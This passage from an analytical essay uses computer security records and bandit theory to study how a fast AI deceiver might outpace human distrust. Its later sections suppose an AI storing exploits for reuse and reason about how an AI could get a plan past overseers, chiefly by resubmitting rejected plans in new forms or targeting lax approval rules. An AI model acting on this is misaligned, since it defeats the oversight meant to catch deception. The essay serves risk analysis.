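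False alarms are another weakness of human distrust. The body screens its immune cells against its own tissue in advance, although this screening sometimes fails and causes autoimmune disease. People have no equally thorough way to check which honest messages a new suspicion would lead them to reject.

The parts of a body also survive or die together, so they all benefit from a working defence. But a phone company that carries scam calls may lose nothing when a customer is robbed, and an AI developer may profit from a chatbot that flatters people. Even with the fastest filters available, these companies could lack a reason to use them.

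Finally, beating one attacker can leave the defender weaker against others. Measles gives people lifelong immunity to itself, but according to Clark and Sinn it can destroy up to 73% of their antibodies against other diseases, which then take two or three years to recover. The vaccine does not have this effect. Similarly, someone who distrusts all newspapers after one false story is safe from the next one, but has lost a source that could have warned them about other deceptions.

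## When has speed decided contests in computer security?

Attacks on computers run at machine speed and leave logs, so researchers can often time attackers and defenders closely. The record includes attacks that never changed, attacks that changed at random, and attacks on the people using the computers.

### A worm that took ten minutes

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anybody clicking a link or opening a file. On Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, and the researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines. Slammer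 carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

Slammer was a fixed exploit that sent the same 376 bytes of code from every infected machine to random addresses. The Code Red worm of 2001 had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply, but Slammer fitted into a single data packet and needed no reply. An infected machine could therefore send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. A blind search can't gain speed this way, because it needs replies to learn anything.

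The worm spread despite two mistakes in the code that picked addresses. Because of these mistakes, any one copy could reach only some of the internet, but the copies started from different points and together covered nearly all of it.

People responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the kind of traffic that Slammer used. But *Inside the Slammer Worm*, a later article by the same team (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), concludes that this did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, since little important traffic used the same channel. If it had spread through the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm. General distrust of messages does similar harm, because people also reject the useful ones.

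The owners of the infected machines had about six months to protect them before the ten minutes in which Slammer spread. A researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch, a correction to the software, before anyone announced the flaw publicly. Slammer could not infect a patched machine, however fast it spread.

Code Red shows how little Slammer's extra speed added to its number of victims. Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, about 260 times more slowly than Slammer, yet it infected about 359,000 machines, nearly five times the number counted for Slammer. Most owners of machines exposed to Code Red took 16 days to remove the flaw, and thousands had not done so after six weeks. Both worms spread much faster than that. Once an attack is much faster than the response, the number of unprotected targets matters more than any further speed. Similarly, the scammers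 in the two-channel game gained little from their last hundredfold increase in speed.

### How quickly would a defence have had to react?

An automatic defence might have stopped either worm without waiting for patches. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red to find out how fast such a defence would have to be. The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines over 24 hours in at least 95% of simulated outbreaks.

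They compared two defences, and at first assumed that every machine used them. One blocks infected machines individually as it discovers them. To stop the outbreak, it had to act within 20 minutes of each infection. Roughly one in 12,000 of the about 4.3 billion possible addresses belongs to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine trying ten addresses a second takes about 20 minutes to find its next victim. A machine blocked sooner than that infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

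The other defence recognises a pattern in the worm's code and blocks every copy that contains it, whichever machine sent it. It could take up to two hours to act, six times as long as blocking individual machines, because one detection protects everyone against all later copies. This is like learning to recognise a type of scam rather than keeping a list of scammers' phone numbers.

Faster worms leave much less time. If a worm made 100 tries a second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes when blocking machines, or 18 minutes when blocking the pattern, to hold infections to 10%. At 1,000 tries a second, even blocking the pattern had to begin within two minutes. Slammer would have been even harder to contain because each infected machine found about seven victims a minute at first. A defence that blocked machines individually would therefore have had about nine seconds. One that blocked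 the pattern would have had about 80 seconds before the worm, starting from a single machine, passed 1% of its eventual victims.

A fast reaction also can't make up for gaps in coverage. Moore and colleagues simulated a defence in which only the 100 best-connected networks blocked the worm. Those networks covered 99.7% of the routes between vulnerable networks, but a worm making 100 tries a second still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining routes, even if the defence reacted instantly. Putting the defence at the edges of half of all customer networks, more than 5,000 of them, worked less well and could not hold even the simulated Code Red to 10% of vulnerable machines.

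Most deceptions do not spread the way worms do, because someone who falls for a scam usually does not send it on, whereas an infected machine immediately starts attacking others. Growth like Slammer's would need each victim to pass on the exploit, as happens when a fraudster takes over someone's account and writes to their friends. If one sender contacts everybody directly, a warning that reaches 99.7% of people protects about that share of the population.

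### Programs that rewrite themselves

Blocking a pattern works only if every copy contains it. *Polymorphic* malware changes its form as it spreads, so each copy does the same thing but looks different to a scanner. In the extreme case, Moore and colleagues note, every infected machine would need its own pattern, and blocking patterns would be equivalent to blocking machines individually. Defenders would then have to react within 20 minutes instead of two hours to stop the simulated Code Red, although it would spread no faster. Variety can therefore help an attacker by making what defenders learn from one copy less useful against others.

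A common method is to encrypt the main part of the program differently in each copy. The short routine that decrypts it has to remain unencrypted, so the program varies that too, for example by adding instructions that have no effect. None of this requires knowledge of the patterns a scanner looks for.

This variety impairs the attacker's software much less than mutations impair influenza, because an attacker can change how software looks without changing what it does.

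Scanner makers responded by checking things that were harder to change. Their software can run a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, wait for it to decrypt itself, and look for the familiar pattern. It can also watch for harmful actions, such as rapidly encrypting all of a user's files. Some scanners treat a file as suspicious if almost nobody else has it, so making many variants of a program can make each one more suspicious.

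These methods changed what attackers had to vary. An attacker can easily make a thousand new disguises for malware, but it is hard to find many ways to hold someone's files to ransom without touching them. The contest continued because the methods have weaknesses. Some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects the simulated computer, and a scanner that treats rare files as suspicious will sometimes block legitimate software that few people use.

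Malware authors can obtain a copy of the scanner and test new variants on it in private until one gets through. The defender learns nothing from the failed attempts, and the results hold on the victim's computer because it runs the same program. Scanner makers can limit this by keeping some checks on their own servers, where a test reveals the new variant to them. Someone trying to deceive people, however, can practise privately only on simulated people, who react differently from real ones.

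### How long does a phishing attack last?

Phishing sites depend on deceiving people, so they are closer to the contest between an AI system and human distrust. Researchers usually can't see who visits a criminal's website. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) got around this by working with a large financial company that criminals often impersonated. Visits to many fake pages left traces in the company's records because the pages loaded logos or other files from its servers, and some sent victims back to the real site afterwards. If a visitor's browser had already been to the real site, the company could often match the visit to a customer's account and check for later fraud.

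The researchers used records from October 2018 to September 2019 covering 404,628 distinct phishing addresses. They measured the following timeline for visitors whose accounts were later compromised, with average times counted from the first victim's visit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 hour before | First visit by someone other than a victim, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 hours 44 minutes | Anti-phishing organisations detect the attack |
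| About 11 hours | Browser warnings have reduced the attack's success to 44% of its earlier level |
| About 16 hours | Browser warnings have reduced it to below 10% |
| About 21 hours | Last victim's visit |

In the nine hours before defenders detected the page, 63% of its victims visited it. The attacker did not have to adapt the page during that time, because defenders had not yet noticed it. Defenders lost more time after detection, while warnings spread to people's browsers.

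Even when defenders lost this race, they could sometimes still protect the money. Of the visitors whom the company recognised as customers, 7.4% later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after their visit. The earliest came within an hour, but the number grew steadily over two weeks, so most of the fraud probably happened after defenders knew about the page. The company used the same records to secure tens of thousands of accounts. A deception that succeeds in minutes can take days to cause most of its harm, which gives defenders who can identify the victims more time to act.

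The averages also don't reflect the most damaging attacks. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. The campaign with the most recorded customer visits lasted 259 days, and another attracted nearly 50,000 visits in a single day. Oest and colleagues attribute the success of such attacks partly to "cloaking", in which a site shows its fake page to victims and a harmless one to security companies' automated visitors. A page that avoids discovery this way can last for months without changing, so its survival doesn't depend on outrunning the response.

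Attackers also varied the parts that were easiest to change. Of the phishing emails that the researchers matched to a page, only 4% linked directly to the page's final address. The others went through at least one intermediate link, so blocking the address in an email did not necessarily block the page. Polymorphic malware similarly changes its visible part while keeping the part that carries out the attack.

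The method misses fake pages that load nothing from the company and never send victims back to it. It detected activity on about 39% of the known phishing sites impersonating the company, and the others may have behaved differently. The study also predates current AI systems. Better-written messages could make more recipients click, but they would not by themselves lengthen the time before detection, which depends on how soon someone finds the page and how fast the warning spreads.

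### When is it worth giving up?

Many security contests have no final winner. A thief steals a password, the owner changes it, and the thief steals the new one. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which an attacker and a defender both want to control the same resource. Either can take control at any time by making a move, but every move carries a penalty. Neither can see the other's moves, so they find out who was in control only when they move. A player's score is the share of time in control minus the average penalty for moving.

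Suppose that both players move at regular intervals, starting at a random time. The defender moves at rate α₀ and each move costs k₀. The attacker moves at rate α₁, no faster than the defender, and each move costs k₁. The scores are then:

- Defender: 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − k₀α₀
- Attacker: α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁

The chance that the attacker moves between two of the defender's moves is α₁/α₀. If he does, the move is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so he keeps control for half of it on average. This gives the term α₁/(2α₀). The last term in each line is the cost of moving.

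It follows that the attacker loses by playing at all if the defender moves more often than once every 2k₁ units of time. Suppose stealing a password costs the attacker as much as ten days of access are worth to him. If the owner changes the password slightly more often than every 20 days, each theft gives the attacker slightly less than ten days of access on average. The attacker then does best to give up, no matter how fast he could steal passwords.

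Whether this is worthwhile for the owner depends on how much each change lowers her score. The table shows her score when she changes the password about every 20 days and the attacker has given up.

| Cost of each change, in days of control | Share of the account's value spent on changes | Owner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% | 95% |
| 10 days | 50% | 50% |
| 25 days | 125% | −25% |

The owner moves at the same speed in all three rows. In the last row, that speed would drive the attacker away, but she would lose more than the account is worth to her, so she has to slow down. The formulas of van Dijk and colleagues give an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing speed while the other's speed stays the same. The owner changes the password every 125 days, the attacker steals it every 50 days, and he controls the account 80% of the time. Her score is zero, no better than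 if she gave up.

The attacker can also benefit from knowing the owner's timing. If she changes the password at regular intervals and he can find out when she last did so, he can strike immediately after each change and stay in control most of the time. She can prevent this by choosing the intervals at random from an exponential distribution, which makes a change equally likely at every moment, however long it has been since the last one. His best strategy is then to move at regular intervals, ignoring what he has learned about her timing. A model of the target does not help predict what the target leaves to chance, as is also true of people who choose randomly which channel to trust.

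FlipIt fits stolen passwords better than false beliefs. Changing a password locks the thief out completely, but checking a fact may not undo months of slanted advice. The attacker's tenth success also takes as much effort as his first, so the game leaves out the distrust that people acquire. A person could still apply its lesson about unseen moves by checking an AI adviser against an independent source from time to time, even without evidence that something is wrong. These checks are worth making more often when they take less effort.

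### Do better tools help both sides equally?

Attackers try to find and exploit software flaws before developers fix them. Both sides can use AI to find flaws faster, so it is not obvious which side gains more.

In FlipIt, a defender who moves just fast enough to drive the attacker away scores 1 − k₀/(2k₁), which depends only on the ratio of the defender's cost per move, k₀, to the attacker's, k₁. A tool that cuts both costs to a tenth therefore doesn't change the score. But a tool that only speeds up the search for flaws leaves the rest of the defender's work as slow as before. Somebody still has to write the fix, check that it breaks nothing, distribute it and get it installed.

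Suppose that attackers and developers independently find the same flaw every 20 days. Attackers need another 2 days to exploit it. Developers need 3 days to write a fix, and owners take 16 days to install it, as most did after Code Red. Attackers are ready on day 22 and most machines are safe on day 39, so each flaw stays open to attack for 17 days. On average, just under one flaw is open at any time.

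If AI makes everything except installation ten times faster, attackers are ready after 2.2 days and most machines are safe after 18.3 days. Each flaw stays open for about 16 days, almost as long as before, but a new one now appears every 2 days, so about eight are open at any time. If installation also becomes ten times faster, the number falls back to just under one. The old balance returns here only if installation, the defenders' slowest step, also speeds up, whether through AI or something else.

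The 16-day figure dates from 2001, and automatic updates have since removed much of the delay on ordinary phones and computers. Equipment that must not stop, such as hospital machines, can still take far longer to update. A program's maintainers may also become the slowest step. If tools report 30 real flaws a month and the maintainers can fix 10, the backlog grows by 20 a month. False reports make this worse because somebody has to read them too. Tools that write and test fixes could help, but a faulty fix can break the systems it is meant to protect, so maintainers have reason to keep checking the fixes.

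Unlike attackers, developers can search a program for flaws before its release. At that stage there are no installed copies to attack and no owners who must install a fix, so removing a flaw avoids a race with attackers. This advantage is greatest for new software and smallest for old programs that millions of machines already run. How long such a race could continue also depends on whether the supply of flaws runs out.

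Human defences against deception have a similar slow step. AI may help a bank recognise a new scam within seconds, but a warning protects only customers who receive it and take it seriously before they act. The bank can avoid that delay by blocking the payment.

### Removing what the deceiver needs

A hardware security key is a small device that a person plugs into a computer to prove their identity when logging in. Its response is tied to the address of the website that requests it, so a response given to a fake site does not work on the real one. Even an owner who is completely deceived and types in their password can't give the attacker what the real site requires.

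In the best-known result, Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on a work account since early 2017, when it began requiring everyone to use physical security keys. That was about a year and a half without a known success. The claim is Google's own, and the report gives no earlier rate for comparison. Still, the result contrasts with phishing training at UC San Diego Health, which cut failures by only 1.7 percentage points.

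In another case, Cloudflare, an internet security company, reports that its employees received convincing text messages linking to a false login page, as part of a campaign against more than 130 companies. The messages fooled employees into giving up their login details, but the attackers could not log in without a key. Cloudflare sells security services that include this protection, so it has a reason to publicise the story.

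The form of a login check affects how well it stops attackers. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) used data from more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts to compare 14 extra checks that Google could require when a login looked suspicious. Checks based on what a person knows stopped as few as 10% of attempts that began with phishing, presumably because an attacker who can trick someone into revealing a password can also ask for the answer to a security question. Checks that required a device the person owned stopped over 94% of them.

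Some device checks still depend on the person's judgement. According to Google's *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019), a code sent by text message helped block 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones, while a prompt on the person's phone helped block 99% of bulk attacks and 90% of targeted ones. Both stopped every automated attack. A texted code is weaker partly because the person can read it out or type it into a false page, whereas a security key involves no code to hand over. Oest and colleagues note that some phishing software also intercepts texted codes in real time.

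Such checks also keep out honest users. In one experiment that Google describes, 38% of people did not have their phone with them when they needed it. Doerfler and colleagues found that 52% of a sample of 1.2 million legitimate users failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got into their accounts within a short period. Organisations that issue keys must also deal with people who lose them.

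If an account accepts either a security key or a texted code, an attacker can use a fake site to tell the user that the key isn't working and ask for the code. Security keys prevent this kind of phishing only if the account has no weaker way to log in, including through the process for people who have lost their key.

A key also doesn't protect someone if a fraudster persuades them to log in to their real bank and send the money. Stopping that takes a fixed rule about payments, such as a delay on large transfers.

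Such a rule is much harder to build against misleading advice. A security key can distinguish a fake bank site from the real one because their addresses differ, but a chatbot's honest and slanted answers come from the same source.

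## How quickly must new exploits be found to stay ahead of distrust?

When no device or fixed rule can block a deception, people have to rely on their own distrust, and the deceiver needs exploits they haven't yet learned to reject. How quickly the deceiver must find new ones depends on how long distrust lasts and how much it covers. The calculations below mostly use invented rates because nobody has measured them for real deceptions.

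### Never finding a new one

Suppose that a fraudster sends the same letter year after year. Naive people, who would still believe it, learn to reject it at rate b. Wary people forget the lesson, or give way to newcomers who never learned it, at rate m. The naive share x stops changing when equal numbers of people move in each direction:

m(1 − x) = bx, so x = m/(m + b).

If m is 0.1 a year and b is 1 a year, the naive share settles at about 9%. The exploit never stops working, because there are always newcomers, but the same turnover limits how much it can earn. The table assumes that people learn only by falling for the letter and that m stays at 0.1.

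| Learning rate b, per year | Naive share | Victims per year in a population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 9% | 91 |
| 10 | 1% | 99 |

A fraudster who sends ten times as many letters (the third row compared with the second) gains only eight more victims a year. He can never have more than 100 victims a year, because at most 100 people can become naive each year.

Sending letters faster helps the fraudster more when people warn each other. Suppose that naive people fall for the letter at a rate of 1 a year but learn from warnings at a rate of 9 a year. The fraudster then has about 10 victims a year, compared with 91 without warnings. If he sends letters ten times as fast, he reaches more people before the warnings do and has about 52 victims a year, though the ceiling is still 100.

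The Spanish Prisoner fraud has lasted about two centuries. The swindler writes a letter claiming to be in prison, usually in Spain, and offers a share of a hidden fortune to anyone who advances a small sum to release it. The Appendix's *Proto-Spam* (2013) traces the fraud in Britain to the Peninsular War of the early nineteenth century at the latest, with new waves every twenty years or so. In 1910 the police put warnings in post offices across the country, but the letters kept coming. Victims were often too embarrassed to tell anyone, which would have slowed the spread of warnings.

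In 1908 Harry Robertson told the police that he had just received the fourth such letter of his life. He found its new details "rather amusing". Robertson was plainly immune, but four letters in a lifetime is very little practice. If people received one letter a decade and always learned from it, b would be 0.1 and, by the formula, half the population would be naive.

The fraud's history fits the formula but doesn't confirm it, because the waves also followed Spain's civil wars, which supplied fresh stories of wrongful imprisonment. The Appendix links a surge in the early 1900s to easier international post and the Spanish-American War. Turnover may explain why the fraud could return, and the wars may explain its timing. The swindlers also updated the war and the prisoner's name in their letters, but they kept the request for an advance, which The MIT Press Reader's *A Brief History of the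 Internet’s Favorite Scam* traces to today's scam emails. The fraud was already considered old in 1898, when the *New York Times* ran an article titled "An Old Swindle Revived", which Priceonomics quotes.

Influenza is a cleaner case because the exploit was almost unchanged. The H1N1 type disappeared from people after another type replaced it in 1957, then came back in 1977. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, reports that its surface proteins were remarkably similar to those of the 1950s, and that the epidemic was almost entirely restricted to people under 25. Most of them had been born too late to have been exposed to it before. Twenty years of births had produced a new population for the virus to infect, even though it had not adapted to get round anyone's immunity.

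A virus that had circulated unnoticed for those twenty years should have changed a great deal. Kilbourne left the virus's origin open but noted the "disturbing" possibility that it had been in a freezer. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* considers a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial most likely. If so, the virus depended on people to store it. An AI system could likewise store its exploits and bring them back once enough people had forgotten them.

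The second run, like the first, left a population that had been exposed to the virus. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, the virus circulated for more than 25 years, mainly among people born after 1957, until every age group had experience of it.

### Replacing exploits as they wear out

A blind search can replace exploits instead of waiting for people to forget them. The average number of working exploits equals the rate of discovery multiplied by the average working life. The search described earlier could test 120 versions a day on a million contacts. If one version in 500 works, it finds 0.24 exploits a day, and if each lasts 30 days, it has about 7 working exploits on average.

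If people learn only specific distrust and discoveries come at random, the chance of having no live exploit at a given moment is e^(−n), where n is the average number of live exploits. That chance is 5% when n = 3, so a deceiver who wants something that works 95% of the time has to find about three exploits per average working life, however much individual lifetimes vary. This means one every ten days for exploits that last 30 days, and three or four a day for exploits as short-lived as the phishing pages that Oest and colleagues timed, whose last victim arrived about 21 hours after the first. Neither pace looks difficult for a computer with a large audience.

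General distrust is a much bigger problem for the search because it also spoils exploits that nobody has found yet. Suppose it halves the number of live exploits every 60 days while the search continues at the same speed.

| Day | Live exploits, on average | Chance of having at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 99.9% |
| 120 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 240 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 360 | 0.11 | 11% |

To keep seven exploits live, the search would have to double its speed every 60 days. After 360 days it would need 64 million contacts a day, and after two years about 4 billion, or roughly half the people on Earth. As long as distrust keeps growing, even a very large advantage in speed only delays the decline. A search ten times as fast from the beginning would delay it by about 200 days.

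But distrust might not keep growing, because it also makes people reject honest messages. If general distrust stopped after three halvings, the search would be left with 0.9 live exploits on average, and would have at least one 59% of the time. A tenfold increase in speed would then raise the average to 9 and keep it there. So the same increase that only delays failure when distrust keeps growing would let the search stay ahead permanently if distrust levelled off while some exploits still worked.

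The search needs about 8,300 contacts to compare each version reliably, so if one version in 500 works, it sends over 4 million messages per working exploit. Nearly all of those messages test versions that don't work, and people may learn to distrust the whole class from these failures. If a model of the target could pick out promising versions in advance, so that one in 50 worked, the search would produce ten times as many exploits from the same number of messages. Without the model, the search would have to send ten times as many messages to match that, which would probably make distrust grow faster.

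Having many working exploits at once mainly protects the system against losing any one of them, unless the exploits also damage people's defences, as HIV damages the immune system.

### What learning theory guarantees

Mathematicians study a similar problem called the *multi-armed bandit*, after a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. In each round, a learner picks one machine and sees only what that machine pays. Its *regret* is how much less it earns than the best possible sequence of choices would have earned.

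*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) studies options whose rewards shrink the more a learner chooses them. One example is an advertisement that loses its effect on a user who keeps seeing it. A learner that knew every reward in advance would do best by always choosing the option with the highest next reward. Because the learner doesn't know the rewards, the paper's method averages the most recent ones from each option and picks the option with the highest average.

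Old results can be badly misleading. In one simulation, an option gives an average reward of 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 after that, while a second option always gives 0.5. Over 30,000 rounds, a learner that averaged the first option's whole history would never have reason to switch, because that average would still be 0.55 at the end. A deceiver that gave too much weight to its past successes would likewise keep using an exploit after a better one was available.

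Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018) improved the guarantee in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*. Their method compares options over a short recent period, discards the clearly worse ones, then repeats the comparison over longer and longer periods. With K options and T rounds, its regret grows roughly as √(KT), which is about as good as any method can do when options never wear out. This is slower growth than the K^(1/3)T^(2/3) that Levine and colleagues had guaranteed. Neither method needs to know in advance how quickly options wear out, and neither represents why. Search without such a model can therefore be about as efficient when options wear out as when they don't.

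That is less alarming than it sounds, because the method is compared with the best use of *the same K options*. If all ten of a fraudster's scripts wear out completely, even the best possible schedule earns almost nothing from then on, so a method that also earns almost nothing still meets its guarantee.

The guarantee is also weak for exploits that rarely succeed. The theorem of Seznec and colleagues allows a loss of up to about 77,000 successes in a million contacts with ten options, with the constants included and the standard noise value for success-or-failure trials. An exploit that works on 5% of people could produce only 50,000 successes in that many contacts, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that scale. At 100 million contacts, the permitted loss is about 880,000 out of 5 million successes, so the guarantee becomes useful. The method may do much better in practice than its worst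 case, but a deceiver with few targets can't rely on that.

A further assumption is that an option loses value only through its own use, as it does under specific distrust. An option could also lose value over time, whether or not it is used, as a trick about a current news story would. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that when both kinds of decline are present, even a learner that knows every option's current value and always takes the highest can fail. Suppose that one trick works 60% of the time for its first 100 uses, whenever those come, and another works 50% of the time but only for the next 100 rounds. Over 200 rounds, using the better trick first gives 60 successes, because the other expires before it is used. Using the expiring trick first gives 110. To choose correctly, the deceiver has to foresee how people will change, which takes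 at least a simple model of them.

General distrust fits neither description, because using one exploit lowers the value of others the deceiver hasn't used, so none of these guarantees covers it.

*Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2022) studies a learner with an unlimited supply of options. The learner keeps each option until the option's estimated value falls below a threshold, then discards it and tries a new one, which is very close to continuing blind search. If each use lowers an option's payoff by at most ρ, the unavoidable worst-case loss over T rounds grows as the larger of ρ^(1/3)T and √T. The first term is proportional to T, so the learner falls short by a roughly constant amount per round. Ignoring constants, if each use lowers the success rate by one part in a million, the shortfall is about one percentage point per use. Reducing wear a thousandfold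 reduces the shortfall only tenfold. The learner can still earn indefinitely, unlike one with a fixed stock of rotting options, but only if good new options keep turning up.

Other results concern options that recover when rested. Immorlica and Kleinberg introduced *recharging bandits* in 2018. According to *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023), they showed how to construct schedules as close to the best as one likes, if each extra round of rest adds no more to the payoff than the one before and the payoff never jumps. The same paper describes later methods that need fewer assumptions but have weaker guarantees, and others that learn a schedule from experience. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), a heavily used option can become worse than offering nothing, in which case a deceiver would do best to keep quiet for a while.

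If people forget what they learn from being deceived, a deceiver can keep reusing a fixed set of exploits. Suppose that it runs one campaign a year, that each campaign reaches and teaches everyone, and that people lose each lesson at the earlier rate of 10% a year. After an exploit has gone unused for T years, a share 1 − e^(−0.1T) of people are naive to it again. With a single exploit, about 10% of people would be naive at each campaign. Rotating ten exploits raises that share to 63%, and rotating twenty raises it to 86%, with no need to discover any more. The plan fails if the lessons generalise, because people who have learned to reject any request for advance payment don't need to remember the particular story that came with it.

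### Do exploits run out?

None of this settles how many exploits there are to find. The best evidence on whether such a supply runs out comes from software flaws, which researchers can count and date.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla tested whether finding and fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer behind. His model assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of undiscovered flaws, so it should fall as flaws are found. He found no significant fall in the four programs he studied, which included Windows NT 4.0, with 111 known flaws, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would make the supply of flaws effectively endless, but failing to detect a decline in noisy data is weak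 evidence that there was none.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did find a decline. They examined 7.5 years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 87 had been there since before the study began. People found 39 of these old flaws during the first five releases, 33 during the next five and 15 during the last five. The stock of old flaws shrank slowly, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, while new code introduced the other 53 flaws. The study could not measure how hard people were looking, so part of the decline might reflect fading interest.

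A longer follow-up, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covers 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable over time, though their developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

Attackers can also keep their finds secret. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that these exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, with a 5.7% chance per year that somebody else would find the same flaw. About a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted a decade or more (The Intercept, 2017). By the rule of three finds per working life, an attacker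 would need to find only one such flaw every 2.3 years to have one available 95% of the time.

A low rate of rediscovery suggests a large stock of flaws, since two groups searching a small stock would often find the same ones. The figures may be unreliable, though. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public rather than how often rivals found them in secret. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes a practitioner who puts the average life of an exploit nearer to one year. Even with that shorter life, three finds a year would be enough.

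AI has started to change how quickly security flaws are found. In 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox's developers had fixed 22 security flaws found with one Anthropic model and then 271 found with a later one, Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could "finally find them all". He may be right, but finding so many flaws could mean either that few are left or that there were more than anyone thought. A more useful test would be whether later, equally strong searches using different methods keep finding flaws that the first one missed.

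Much of this may not apply to people. A software fix permanently removes a flaw from every copy that installs it, usually without harming anything else. People learn to recognize a deception one at a time, they forget, and their children have to learn it again. New technology also gives deceivers new opportunities, much as new code gave attackers new flaws in OpenBSD. Voice cloning, for example, gave them a new way to exploit people's trust in familiar voices.

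On the other hand, exploits of people may be much less independent of each other than software flaws are. If thousands of scam scripts all rely on the same request for money, counting each script separately would greatly overstate the number of exploits. Nobody has a list of human weaknesses like the databases of software flaws, so we can't say how many there are or how quickly they would run out.

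How soon running out of exploits would matter depends on how many there are and how fast the search is. If the search above draws from a stock of 1,000 exploits, starts by finding 0.24 a day, and slows in proportion as the stock shrinks, it will use half the stock in about eight years. With a stock of 100, it will take about 290 days. In the earlier example, general distrust halved the yield every 60 days. Exhaustion would be that fast only if there were about 21 exploits in total, or about 210 for a search ten times as fast. A deceiver of ordinary speed would therefore probably meet general distrust long before it ran out of things to try, but for a very fast one, the main effect of speed might be to use up the supply.

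### Some of many people, or a few particular ones

The Spanish prisoner swindler of 1905, who signed himself Luis Ramos, was careless. He wrote to men who had been dead for years, and he sent one London shopkeeper, Paul Webb, a letter addressed to somebody else. Webb eventually went to the police. None of this stopped Ramos, because he had other targets, including a Mrs McAllister, who sent £60. A later swindler, "Vincente Olivier" of Mexico City, used a typewriter and the addresses in *Who's Who* to write to far more people with much less care.

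An exploit that rarely works can still succeed if there are enough targets. If it works on one person in 1,000, it will probably work on about ten people in 10,000, and the other 9,990 can protect those ten only by warning them. Rescorla cites Anderson's argument that software attackers have a similar advantage. If a program contains many flaws that are each hard to find, an attacker needs to find only one, while the defender has to find them all.

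A deceiver who has to fool one particular person can't write off failures in this way. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure has a probability q of exposing the deceiver for good. If neither happens, the deceiver tries again. The chance of succeeding before being exposed is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

| Chance that an attempt works | If 10% of failures expose the deceiver | If 50% do |
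|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% |

The formula doesn't include the rate of attempts, so making them a thousand times faster brings success or exposure sooner but does not change which comes first. An exploit that works once in a thousand attempts, like a mass fraudster's, is therefore nearly useless here. The system can improve its odds by raising p on the early attempts, which a model of the target can make possible, or by lowering q, which requires failures that look innocent.

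Requiring several people to agree makes the task harder still, and the rule for approval matters more than the size of the group. If three overseers judge a plan independently and each has a 5% chance of being fooled, all three will accept it on average once in 8,000 attempts. But if any one of them can approve it alone, the deceiver needs to fool only one of the three.

Overseers also lose the protection if they judge each attempt as if it were the first. If an AI system can resubmit a rejected plan in a new form, and nobody records the earlier attempts or grows more suspicious because of them, then q is zero and the formula gives 1. Any search with some chance of success will eventually get through, and a faster search will get through sooner.
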